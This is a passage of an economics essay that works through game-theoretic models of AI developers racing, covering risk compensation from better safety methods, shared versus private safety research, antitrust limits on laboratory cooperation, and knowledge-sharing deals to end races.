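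The two-firm example behaves the same way. Without a boundary, each firm chooses $p = A/3$ and the risk is 33 percent. If performance is capped at 2, both firms choose 1 when $A = 3$, which is half of what they could reach. When $A$ rises to 6, they both choose 2 and the risk is still 33 percent. When $A$ rises to 12, they would choose 4 without the cap, but they stay at 2 and the risk falls to 17 percent. If safety effort is measured as the share of reachable performance that firms hold back, it falls from half to zero when $A$ rises to 6 and stays at zero when $A$ rises to 12, although only the second increase reduces the risk.

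After the breakthrough but before the firms react, $A$ is already 6 and performance is still 1, so the risk is only 17 percent. A slower reaction prolongs this period of lower risk, which has some benefit even if the firms eventually use up the whole gain.

The effect also depends on which firm gets the method. If only one firm has $A = 6$ and the other stays at 3, with no cap, the total risk falls slightly, to 32 percent. The favoured firm runs a 28 percent risk if it wins, while its rival raises its own risk to 38 percent to stay competitive. Modeling Cooperation also lists cases where helping only the leader lowers risk, and adds that helping the laggard can lower it if the leader is already at the boundary.

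### Say which kind of improvement is meant

All of these improvements raise $A$, which makes a given level of safety compatible with proportionally more performance. Other methods work differently. Suppose thieves might steal the winner's system and cause a disaster with it, and are equally likely to succeed whether the system is strong or weak. Better security then multiplies the chance of a safe outcome by some factor $k$, whatever the performance:

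$$u_i = k\,\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\left(1-\frac{p_i}{A}\right)$$

The factor scales every payoff equally, so it doesn't change which choice is best. Both firms stay at $A/3$, so raising $k$ from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the risk from 47 to 40 percent, and no change in their choices offsets the reduction. This fits Modeling Cooperation's finding that safety insights that don't scale with performance reduce risk.

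A method could also make only weaker systems safer. If $A = 3$ and the method makes every system up to performance 1 completely safe but leaves stronger ones as dangerous as before, both firms stay at 1, since going higher would mean giving up perfect safety, and the risk falls to zero.

The rule for winning matters as much as the kind of improvement. In the two-firm example, a firm's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two performances, so a given lead counts for less as both firms perform better. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the odds depend on the absolute gap. With their rule and a decisiveness of 1, the example's solution becomes $p = A - 2$. The risk is again 33 percent at $A = 3$, but 67 percent at $A = 6$. Better safety methods make each extra unit of performance less dangerous, while its effect on the odds of winning stays the same, so the firms choose much higher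 performance.

| Improvement in the two-firm example | Risk before | Risk until firms react | Risk after they react |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ from 3 to 6, no cap | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| $A$ from 6 to 12, performance capped at 2 | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| $k$ from 0.8 to 0.9 | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| Systems up to performance 1 become safe | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| $A$ from 3 to 6, gap decides the winner, no cap | 33% | 17% | 67% |

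A modeller cannot predict how risk will change from the assumption that "safety technology improves" alone. The last row is the least likely to describe real firms. In a note to its announcement, Modeling Cooperation calls higher total risk an edge case that is highly unlikely to apply in practice. It requires an improvement that scales to all levels of performance and a particular rule for who wins. Restoring the cap of 2 in the last row lowers the risk from 67 to 33 percent. According to a separate note, the model omits the possibility that a safety improvement makes researchers more likely to develop technologies that push out the performance boundary. Firms at the boundary would then compensate to some extent, though probably less than firms far below it.

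### Can safety research raise total risk?

Several writers argue that it can, for different reasons. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* makes the argument with only one laboratory. The laboratory chooses a capability level $C$ and survives with probability $e^{-C/S}$, where $S$ is the amount of safety work that others have done. The laboratory values survival at $C + k$ and a catastrophe at zero, so $k$ (unrelated to the factor above) is the value of a life without AI. Its best choice is $C = S - k$, or zero if $S$ is below $k$.

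If $k = 0$, the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work there is, so the offset is complete, as in the two-firm example. If $k = 1$, more safety work can lower the chance of survival. At $S = 1$ the laboratory builds nothing and survival is certain. At $S = 2$ the extra safety work makes a dangerous project worth starting, and the chance of survival falls to 61 percent. At $S = 4$ it is 47 percent. Trammell's analogy is that if aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

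Aircraft also show how the effect ends. Once people were flying routinely, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from reckless flying. In the model, a limit on useful capability has the same result. With $C$ capped at 3, survival falls to a minimum of 47 percent at $S = 4$, then rises to 69 percent at $S = 8$ and 90 percent at $S = 30$. Trammell thinks compensation is usually incomplete, partly because of such limits and partly because people take time to react.

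How much developers compensate for better safety methods by speeding up depends largely on whether they are holding back. One commenter on Trammell's post argued that developers are already going at nearly full speed, so they have almost no room to compensate and safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected more restraint, and so more compensation, once systems promise enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter added that much technical safety work shows people how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer presses ahead. That benefit would remain even if compensation were strong.

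In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai applies the idea to particular problems. Some are obvious to company leaders and governments, who are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves them. Solving these problems brings advanced AI forward, so Dai gives such work a low or even negative value. Other problems are so obscure that leaders would deploy anyway. In the two-firm example, a risk that firms ignore works like $k$. It doesn't affect their choices, so they don't offset the benefit of reducing it. The argument about obvious problems is weaker, because it assumes that leaders will wait for solutions and that a solution makes them less careful about the remaining problems.

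Mistaken beliefs can do more damage than any of this. Suppose a breakthrough raises $A$ from 3 to 6, but both firms believe it is now 12. Without a cap, they choose a performance of 4, and the true risk is 67 percent instead of 33 percent. If they instead believe that $A$ is 4.5, they choose 1.5 and the risk falls to 25 percent. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that people think is less effective than it is. But he also notes that a firm that always overestimates safety by the same proportion reacts to improvements in the same direction as a well-informed one.

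In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach the same conclusion with a philosophical argument in which no one reacts strategically. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher and so fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures likewise do harm if a safety failure is certain to happen, failures of more powerful systems are worse in expectation, and safety measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful.

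The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a failure is certain to happen eventually. Suppose a system's power grows by one unit a year, a failure does damage equal to its power, and only the first failure counts. With a 20 percent chance of failure each year, the expected damage is 5. Halving that chance doubles the expected damage to 10, as the argument predicts. But suppose the danger ends after five years, because people have found a lasting solution or stopped building stronger systems. Halving the chance then lowers the expected damage from 1.7 to 1.1. With these numbers, halving the chance reduces the expected damage if the dangerous period lasts less than about 12 years and increases it if the period lasts longer.

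Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it optimism. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, that near-perfect reliability gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous when systems are powerful. Those are good reasons to doubt that failure can be ruled out forever, but they don't make failure certain, and the calculation above requires only a reasonable chance that the dangerous period ends.

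Another reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to count. *AI Safety* gives the example of a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, yet plainly saves lives. The paper accepts that this complicates the overall effect of safety measures, but questions whether anyone can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. It also discusses measures that limit the damage from a failure, and objects that they often delay failure as well. A reader on the forum LessWrong made the simpler objection that the main safety measure many critics of AI want is a pause, and the argument doesn't apply to a pause because it keeps the climber where she is.

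A broader objection to all these arguments is that they would have condemned most past safety engineering. Engineers in most fields improved safety without worrying about risk compensation, and accidents fell. The best answer is that AI is different. Developers can build systems they do not understand, so a safety method may reduce the risk they perceive by more than it reduces the actual risk, and a first disaster may be too severe to learn from. Safety research could therefore do harm, but these differences do not show that it normally does, and they are more a reason to worry about overrated methods than about safety research in general.

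### What road safety can and cannot tell us

Most measurements of risk compensation come from driving, and their results conflict. Trammell cites Peltzman (1975), who found that drivers largely offset the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. He also cites Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) on NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where the evidence for a large effect is especially strong. But many other studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or no compensation.

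Trammell doesn't think the null results settle the matter. He argues that some effect must exist, because drivers would be more careful if their steering wheels had spikes pointing at their chests. This only rules out an effect of exactly zero. He also argues that the effect may take years to appear, as people gradually notice that cars have become safer and governments adjust speed limits. This is reasonable but hard to test, since one can always say that a missing effect hasn't appeared yet. The ordinary-driving studies remain evidence against assuming that people offset most of a safety gain by taking more risks.

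The contrast between racing and ordinary driving is more useful for AI. A commuter who drives faster saves a few minutes, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Trammell suspects this difference explains much of why compensation is stronger on the racetrack, as the contest models would predict. If AI firms can gain a lot from a small lead and are holding back out of caution, racing is the closer comparison. It still doesn't provide an estimate of the effect for AI. A racing driver has many laps to learn how well a safer car protects, whereas a developer facing an unprecedented disaster has to rely on its beliefs about its safety methods.

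## Let firms fund their own safety research

AI firms employ their own safety researchers, so the quality of safety methods depends partly on how much the firms decide to spend. In the two-firm example, each firm now chooses its $A$ as well as its performance. The outcome depends on whether a firm can keep its findings to itself.

### When each firm keeps its findings

Suppose each unit of $A$ costs a firm $c$, and only the firm that pays can use it:

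$$u_i = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\left(1-\frac{p_i}{A_i}\right) - cA_i$$

The firms choose research and performance at the same time. The choice of performance works as before, so $p = A/3$ and the risk is 1/3. One more unit of $A$ lowers the chance that a win ends in disaster by about $p/A^2$, and the firm wins half the time. It therefore buys research until

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{A^2} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = \frac{1}{6c}$$

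Each firm spends $cA$, which is one sixth of the prize however expensive research is. With $c = 1/18$, both firms choose $A = 3$ and $p = 1$. If research becomes half as expensive, at $c = 1/36$, they choose $A = 6$ and $p = 2$, and both spending and risk stay the same.

Firms in this model invest heavily in safety technology because it lets them go faster. A single firm would set performance close to zero, where it needs almost no safety research. Adding a rival raises both the risk and total safety spending, as a share of the prize, from almost nothing to a third. The two are equal for any number of competing firms, and each extra rival raises both.

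Both firms would be better off if neither did this research. Each ends up with a sixth of the prize after paying for it, whereas each would expect a third if both stopped and kept their existing methods. But a firm that stopped alone would fall behind. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't arise in every model of research. Buccella, Fanti and Gori found in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation* that it can disappear when rivals sell different products, because each firm's own interest then leads to the outcome best for both.

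### When both firms can use the findings

Now suppose research comes first and both firms can use all of it, so the same $A$ applies to both. Without a performance cap, each firm then chooses $p = A/3$ and expects a third of the prize, however large $A$ is. Neither firm funds research, because a shared improvement doesn't raise its own expected payoff.

Safety research becomes worthwhile once firms reach a performance cap. With a cap of 2, a starting $A$ of 3 and $c = 1/200$, both firms are at the cap once $A$ reaches 6, and each expects $\tfrac12(1-2/A)$ before research costs. Another unit of $A$ is then worth about $1/A^2$ to each firm. A firm that considers only its own gain stops funding research when $1/A^2 = c$, at an $A$ of about 14.1, which leaves a risk of 14 percent. If the firms decide on research together but still choose their own speeds, they count both gains and continue until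 $2/A^2 = c$, which raises $A$ to 20 and lowers the risk to 10 percent.

This agreement is worth little to the firms. If they split the cost equally, each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.401 to 0.408, while an agreement to slow down almost completely would give each of them 0.5. It also falls short of what outsiders would want. If a disaster does other people harm equal to three times the value of the prize, the best $A$ is 40, with a risk of 5 percent.

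The firms may not reach the cap on their own. As $A$ rises from 3 to 6, they use the whole improvement to go faster, so the first 3 units of research gain them nothing. At $c = 1/200$, one firm would still fund all of the research if its rival refused to contribute, but at $c = 1/100$ it would lose slightly by doing so. The firms may then be stuck at $A = 3$ and a risk of 33 percent, with each willing to contribute only if it expects the other to. An agreement to fund the research would raise $A$ to 14.1 and cut the risk to 14 percent. Such an agreement can therefore matter most when the first part of the research has no private payoff.

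### What economists know about shared research

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers production costs, and a fraction $\beta$ of its benefit spills over to the rival. If the starting cost per unit is $k$ and firms $i$ and $j$ do research $x_i$ and $x_j$, firm $i$'s new cost per unit is $k - x_i - \beta x_j$.

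One firm's research has two opposite effects on the other. It lowers the rival's costs, but it also lets the firm that paid expand and take sales from its rival. In the solution, firm $i$'s output rises or falls with

$$(2-\beta)\,x_i + (2\beta-1)\,x_j$$

so the rival's research helps firm $i$ only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Firms that act alone ignore this effect on each other, while firms that plan their research jointly take it into account. Joint planning therefore increases research when spillovers are above 0.5 and reduces it when they are below. Suppose, for example, that the price falls by 1 for each unit sold and that research costs each firm $x^2$. Joint planning then more than doubles research at $\beta = 0.9$ and roughly halves it at $\beta = 0.1$.

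In all of these cases, firms do less research than is socially optimal. With large spillovers, firms that coordinate both research and production do even more research than firms that cooperate only on research, because they keep more of the benefit, but they also produce less. With small spillovers, firms that cooperate on nothing do the most research, according to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's (1990) erratum, which corrected the original paper's ranking.

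The two-firm example behaves similarly. When firms keep their findings to themselves and there is no cap, a firm's research mostly helps it take the prize from its rival, so if the firms decided jointly, they would do none. At the cap, research that both can use takes nothing from the rival, so they would do more of it if they decided jointly. But more research benefits customers in the model of production costs, while in the AI example it may only make both firms faster. A modeller therefore has to show that more safety research would lower the risk before calling a low level of it a market failure.

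Firms can do both joint and private research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models this case and finds that the two reinforce each other. With two firms, joint projects make up between 20 and 80 percent of all research, and their share grows with spillovers.

### Which AI safety research firms are likely to neglect

According to the 1990 erratum, general research leaks more than work on a specific product. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly distinguishes improving established AI safety techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, from exploring new ways to build AI systems that are safe by design. The exploratory work has large upfront costs, and rivals can use many of its results, so Trout expects firms to do too little of it.

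A second distinction is whether the research also improves the product. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, and a firm that solved this problem would win customers, so firms have good reason to fund the work. Research on rare catastrophes doesn't reliably bring that advantage. Trout therefore expects competition to produce plenty of safety research on everyday failures and too little on catastrophic ones.

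The evidence for this is suggestive. In a survey Trout cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts said safety research should have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased decisions, the total stayed the same, but fewer experts chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. However, the survey measured opinions about priorities, not what firms spend or what that spending achieves.

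Trout, who works for a startup that insures AI risks, proposes making insurance against AI catastrophes compulsory. If the AI firms jointly owned the insurer, it could fund safety research for all of them. This would amount to a research agreement that no firm could refuse to join. Trout concedes that an insurer would have little reason to fund speculative new designs unrelated to its customers' current products.

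A firm may also publish research for strategic reasons. *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2023) studies two rivals who can freely copy any technology the other reveals. Revealing a good technology can signal strength and discourage the rival, but it also gives the technology away. Usually at most one firm shares. Published safety research is therefore weak evidence that a firm wants its rival to be safer.

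### What competition law lets laboratories agree on

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for AI laboratories to cooperate, including joint tests, exchanges of safety methods, pooled computing power and agreed pauses. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In the two-firm example, such tests mainly measure $A$, while exchanging safety methods would raise it.

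American law treats agreements on research much more leniently than agreements to slow development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement to restrict output without examining its effects, but they judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that contractual joint research ventures are judged by the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount, for ventures that notify the authorities. The act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Felstead concludes that joint safety testing would probably be legal, but that an agreement to pause development runs a considerable risk of automatic condemnation.

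This became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing law gives such agreements only partial protection. Officials were sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

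Firms can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Private parties can sue even if the department approves. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress.

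The law is therefore most lenient towards joint research, the less effective agreement in the two-firm example. Without a cap, joint research leaves the risk at 33 percent, while an agreement on speed removes almost all of it. The example exaggerates this contrast because all of its risk comes from rivalry. It also leaves out customers, who might pay more or wait longer for better products if the firms agreed to slow down. Protecting those customers is the main purpose of competition law, so the example alone can't justify an exemption.

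### Sharing knowledge with a rival that leaves the race

A leading developer could also try to persuade its rival to stop. In the two-firm example, a firm left alone would expect almost the whole prize, so it could offer its rival more than the third of the prize that the rival expects from racing. But once the rival has left, the firm has little reason to keep paying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes that the leader offer knowledge instead of money.

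In their model, two states compete, and one has more AI knowledge. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race with a large gain for the winner and a loss for the other state. Ordinary discoveries are also useful.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps only the discovery that wins the race. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets useful knowledge, and the leader is certain to win. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state does research and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested. In one example, each state's expected loss from accidents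 falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period.

The size of the gap can determine whether the deal holds. In that example, it holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, since it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries, since it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, in some cases without any deal.

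High stakes can make the deal possible. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the leader no longer worries enough about a race to share anything, whatever the gap.

Paying the laggard money can fail because the gap keeps growing. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and returns to the race before that point. The leader foresees that too and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal never starts. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to return, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

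The deal can survive poor monitoring. Even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, cheating may not be worthwhile when transformative AI is far away or accidents are very harmful. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at regular intervals. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the deal then collapses even though nobody cheated.

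Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of these states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, which fits the theory. But the nuclear powers already had the weapon, so the main race was over. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one historian denies the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and that some studies link civilian assistance to more weapons programmes. The treaty shows that states can trade technology for restraint, but it is weak evidence about how large the gap must be.

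The model leaves out safety investment, though according to a footnote, the deal might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. The chance that a researching state causes an accident is fixed, so the deal makes the race safer without improving anyone's safety research. If the leader shared safety methods, the laggard could probably go faster if it returned to the race, judging by the two-firm example. That would strengthen the threat that makes the leader keep the deal, but also make returning more attractive to the laggard.

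A deal between rival firms could break competition law, a problem that states do not face. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before it does. The laggard would then help the leader, the reverse of Stafford and Trager's deal. Felstead thinks that keeping this promise could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

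### Decide who can use the research and when firms choose it

A modeller who makes $A$ endogenous has to decide whether firms keep or publish their findings, and whether they choose research before performance or at the same time. The table gives the results for the two-firm example without a cap, starting from a negligible $A$. Spending is the total for both firms.

| Who can use the research | When firms choose it | Spending, share of prize | Risk |
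|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm that paid | Together with performance | 33% | 33% |
| Only the firm that paid | Before performance | 27% | 33% |
| Both firms | Together with performance | 17% | 33% |
| Both firms | Before performance | 0% | 33% |

When research comes first and the rival can see it, the rival responds to a firm's better methods by taking more risk to keep up. This makes research less valuable, so each firm spends less on it. If half of each firm's findings also leak to the other, total spending falls from 27 to 9 percent of the prize. When firms choose everything at once, each treats its rival's speed as given, so neither expects the other to use improved methods to speed up. That is why they pay for shared research in the third row.

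A model in which firms choose their safety research before their pace suits published work that takes years and that rivals can read before setting their own pace. Secret research is better modeled by having firms choose both at once, because rivals cannot see the research and respond to it. Rivals can also learn some unpublished findings, for instance by watching how a launched product performs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a model in which firms choose how fast they learn, which would also need to include time.

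With a cap of 2, a starting $A$ of 3 and $c = 1/200$, the risk does change, but spending is still a poor guide to it:

| Research arrangement | Spending, share of prize | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its findings | 11.1% | 14% |
| Both use the findings, each firm decides alone | 5.6% | 14% |
| Both use the findings, joint decision | 8.5% | 10% |
| Both use the findings, each decides alone, research costs half as much | 4.3% | 10% |

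Firms that keep their findings to themselves pay twice for the same methods, so spending is highest when risk is higher. Spending is lowest in the lower-risk case because research has become cheaper.

Better safety methods can raise total risk. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states decide whether to deploy a technology before they fully understand it. In one example with low enmity, total risk jumps when the chance that a full-strength deployment causes a disaster falls just below 17 percent, because the laggard then starts deploying too. A model that equates higher safety spending or better safety methods with greater safety leaves out the firms' choice of performance. One way to catch this mistake is to halve the cost of research in the model and check how the probability of disaster changes.

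## Let safety knowledge build up while firms race

So far the two firms in the example have raced only once. Real developers release one system after another, so a firm can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. Safety methods found this year may also work next year. The chance to respond changes the predictions even if nobody learns anything about safety.

### Racing every year

Suppose the two firms compete for a new prize of 1 each year, and a disaster ends all later prizes for both. Each firm values a prize next year at 0.9 of a prize today. If $W$ is what a firm expects from later years, in today's value, the equilibrium risk each year is

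$$\frac{p}{A} = \frac{1}{3+2W}$$

With no future, $W$ is zero and the risk is one third, as before. Here $W$ is 1.5 and the yearly risk is one sixth. The firms are more careful because they would now lose future prizes in a disaster. But they run this risk every year, so the chance of a disaster within ten years is 84 percent. $A$ doesn't appear in the formula, so if safety methods improve every year and nothing limits performance, the firms speed up enough to keep the yearly risk at one sixth.

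This solution assumes that firms ignore what happened in earlier years. Suppose instead that both keep performance close to zero, and each will return to racing permanently if the other speeds up. Restraint then earns each firm 0.5 a year, worth 5 in total. A firm that speeds up wins almost the whole prize for one year and then returns to racing, for a total of 2.5. Restraint therefore holds without a contract, provided that next year's prize is worth at least two thirds of this year's. A firm loses by speeding up if its rival notices within four years, but gains if the rival takes five.

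Racing every year also remains an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down against a rival that will race whatever happens only gives up prizes.

### A safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add safety progress to a race of this kind. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed $g < 1$. While the leader is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. This danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because the existing systems remain dangerous.

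Firm $i$ earns a profit of $e^{\alpha a_i-\beta a_j}$ at each moment, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two firms' capabilities. A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Racing means always going at full speed. When firms pace instead, they move along with the threshold if their capabilities are equal, and a leader that is not too far above the threshold eventually waits for its rival to catch up.

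In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ whenever capability is above the threshold. The result then depends on two cutoffs:

- **Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, only racing can last.** Racing instead of pacing adds $1-g$ to both firms' speed. The extra profit growth is worth more to them than the danger costs.
- **Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.** Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
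- **Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.** A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

When the hazard varies with the distance from the threshold, an average called the effective hazard replaces $\lambda$. In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead can either race at once or wait for a rival that will race regardless. Racing earns it slightly more than waiting (0.3448 versus 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit), so the race continues.

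The table applies the formulas to invented values: $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, a discount rate of 3 and $\lambda=0.3$. Payoffs are per unit of starting profit.

| Speed of safety progress, $g$ | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | What can last | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing | None |
| 0.8 | 0.455 | 0.435 | Either | 0.31 |
| 0.84 | 0.463 | 0.435 | Either | 0.94 |
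| 0.9 | 0.476 | 0.435 | Pacing | Any |

Pacing becomes possible at $g=0.7$, and all-out racing stops being an equilibrium above $g=0.85$. Faster safety progress can therefore move the industry from near-certain eventual disaster to no risk. But at $g=0.8$, it may have no effect if both firms expect a race.

Whether faster safety progress can rule out racing depends on whether the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. If the hazard is constant, the upper cutoff shrinks towards zero as $g$ approaches 1, so fast enough progress rules out racing. If it rises in proportion to the distance, Fudenberg and Koh show that the racing equilibrium can survive however close $g$ gets to 1. At $g=0.5$, with the same $\alpha$, $\beta$ and discount rate, all-out racing is an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That limit falls only to 4 as $g$ approaches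 1. Faster safety progress reduces the extra growth that racing offers over pacing, but it also makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold.

### When a firm cannot see what its rival is doing

The last column of the table covers systems that a firm has built but not released. If rivals see a system only after a lag, a firm can secretly build a lead before they respond. A longer lag makes this more tempting, and faster safety progress makes it less tempting. With any lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome, even at $g=0.9$, though the equilibrium is of a weaker kind that doesn't require every threat to be credible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

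Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies delayed information in a model without safety technology. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. Rivalry can raise that level considerably. In one example, firms that split the profits evenly whatever they do stop at 1.0, while firms whose shares depend on their relative progress may go as far as 3.5.

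Firms push the frontier further when they learn late that a rival has stopped. In a numerical example by Fudenberg and Koh, if this news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With much shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though each firm prefers to stop second. Shortening the delay further then reduces the expected overshoot roughly in proportion.

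Faster news about a rival can also do harm if firms distrust each other. In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and an irrational rival would never stop. Two rational firms can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.56, one firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow. A rule that made AI firms somewhat more transparent could therefore keep them from stopping, even if much greater transparency would help them stop.

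### Why a shared catastrophe may not delay deployment

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more danger favours pacing. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI worth $V$. Deployment costs $I$ and is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise each player loses $D$. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other gets a share $S$ of the value. Their payoffs are

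$$L = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, whether it leads or follows, so this loss doesn't affect that choice. Leading is better than following once $V$ exceeds $I/[(1-2S)\pi]$, but the leader expects a net gain only when $V$ exceeds $[I+(1-\pi)D]/[(1-S)\pi]$. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

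For example, let $S=0$, $I=1$, $\pi=0.5$ and $D=10$. Players deploy once $V$ reaches 2, although deployment is worthwhile only when $V$ is above 12. If $D$ rises to 100, they still deploy at 2, but deployment is worthwhile only above 102.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than anything in the suicide region. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, slowing down reduces the danger, so the size of the danger matters. Tan derives both thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work. His result fits the last days of a race, when a rival is about to act, better than the years before, when waiting could still improve safety.

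If each player's research spending sets its own learning rate, as in Tan's proposed extension, the players' safety levels can differ and $D$ no longer cancels. Tan expects a player with better safety methods to deploy sooner, because letting the rival go first would be dangerous. Suppose one player has $\pi=0.55$, the other has 0.5, and both know it. With $D=10$, the safer player prefers leading to following once $V$ exceeds 0.91, but the other player now prefers to follow until $V$ reaches 3. The safer player only has to deploy before its rival would, so it could use the time until then for more research. A real difference in safety might therefore delay deployment. If both players wrongly believe they are the safer one, both thresholds fall to 0.91 and the race speeds up.

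Tan's May 2026 draft refers to companion work that develops this extension in full. No such paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the effect of private safety research in his model is still an open question.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) makes the learning rate endogenous in a different way. A voluntary intermediary helps laboratories share computing power and data, and charges a fee equal to the extra expected damage from the faster progress. The fees go into a fund for safety research, which raises the learning rate for everyone. In Tan's model with $S=0.1$, $I=1$ and $D=10$, the suicide region closes once $\pi$ reaches 98.75 percent. That takes 44 years if the learning rate stays at 0.1 a year and 11 years if the fund adds 0.05 to the rate every year, though a laboratory may deploy before then.

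Kapelko proves that this can fail if the funded research also improves capabilities. If half of the research does, the region in the example takes 15 years to close and the race speeds up. The fee may also be a problem because it rises in proportion to $D$, although Kapelko expects laboratories to gain far more from cooperating than they pay. With a learning rate of 0.1, five years of research before deployment and $V$ growing by 10 percent a year, laboratories would join only if their combined $V$ exceeded about 1.2 times $D$. With $D=10$, two equal laboratories would refuse to join whenever $V$ was below about 6 each. With the same $S$ and $I$ as before, they would already deploy at a $V$ of about 3.2 each, so they might never join.

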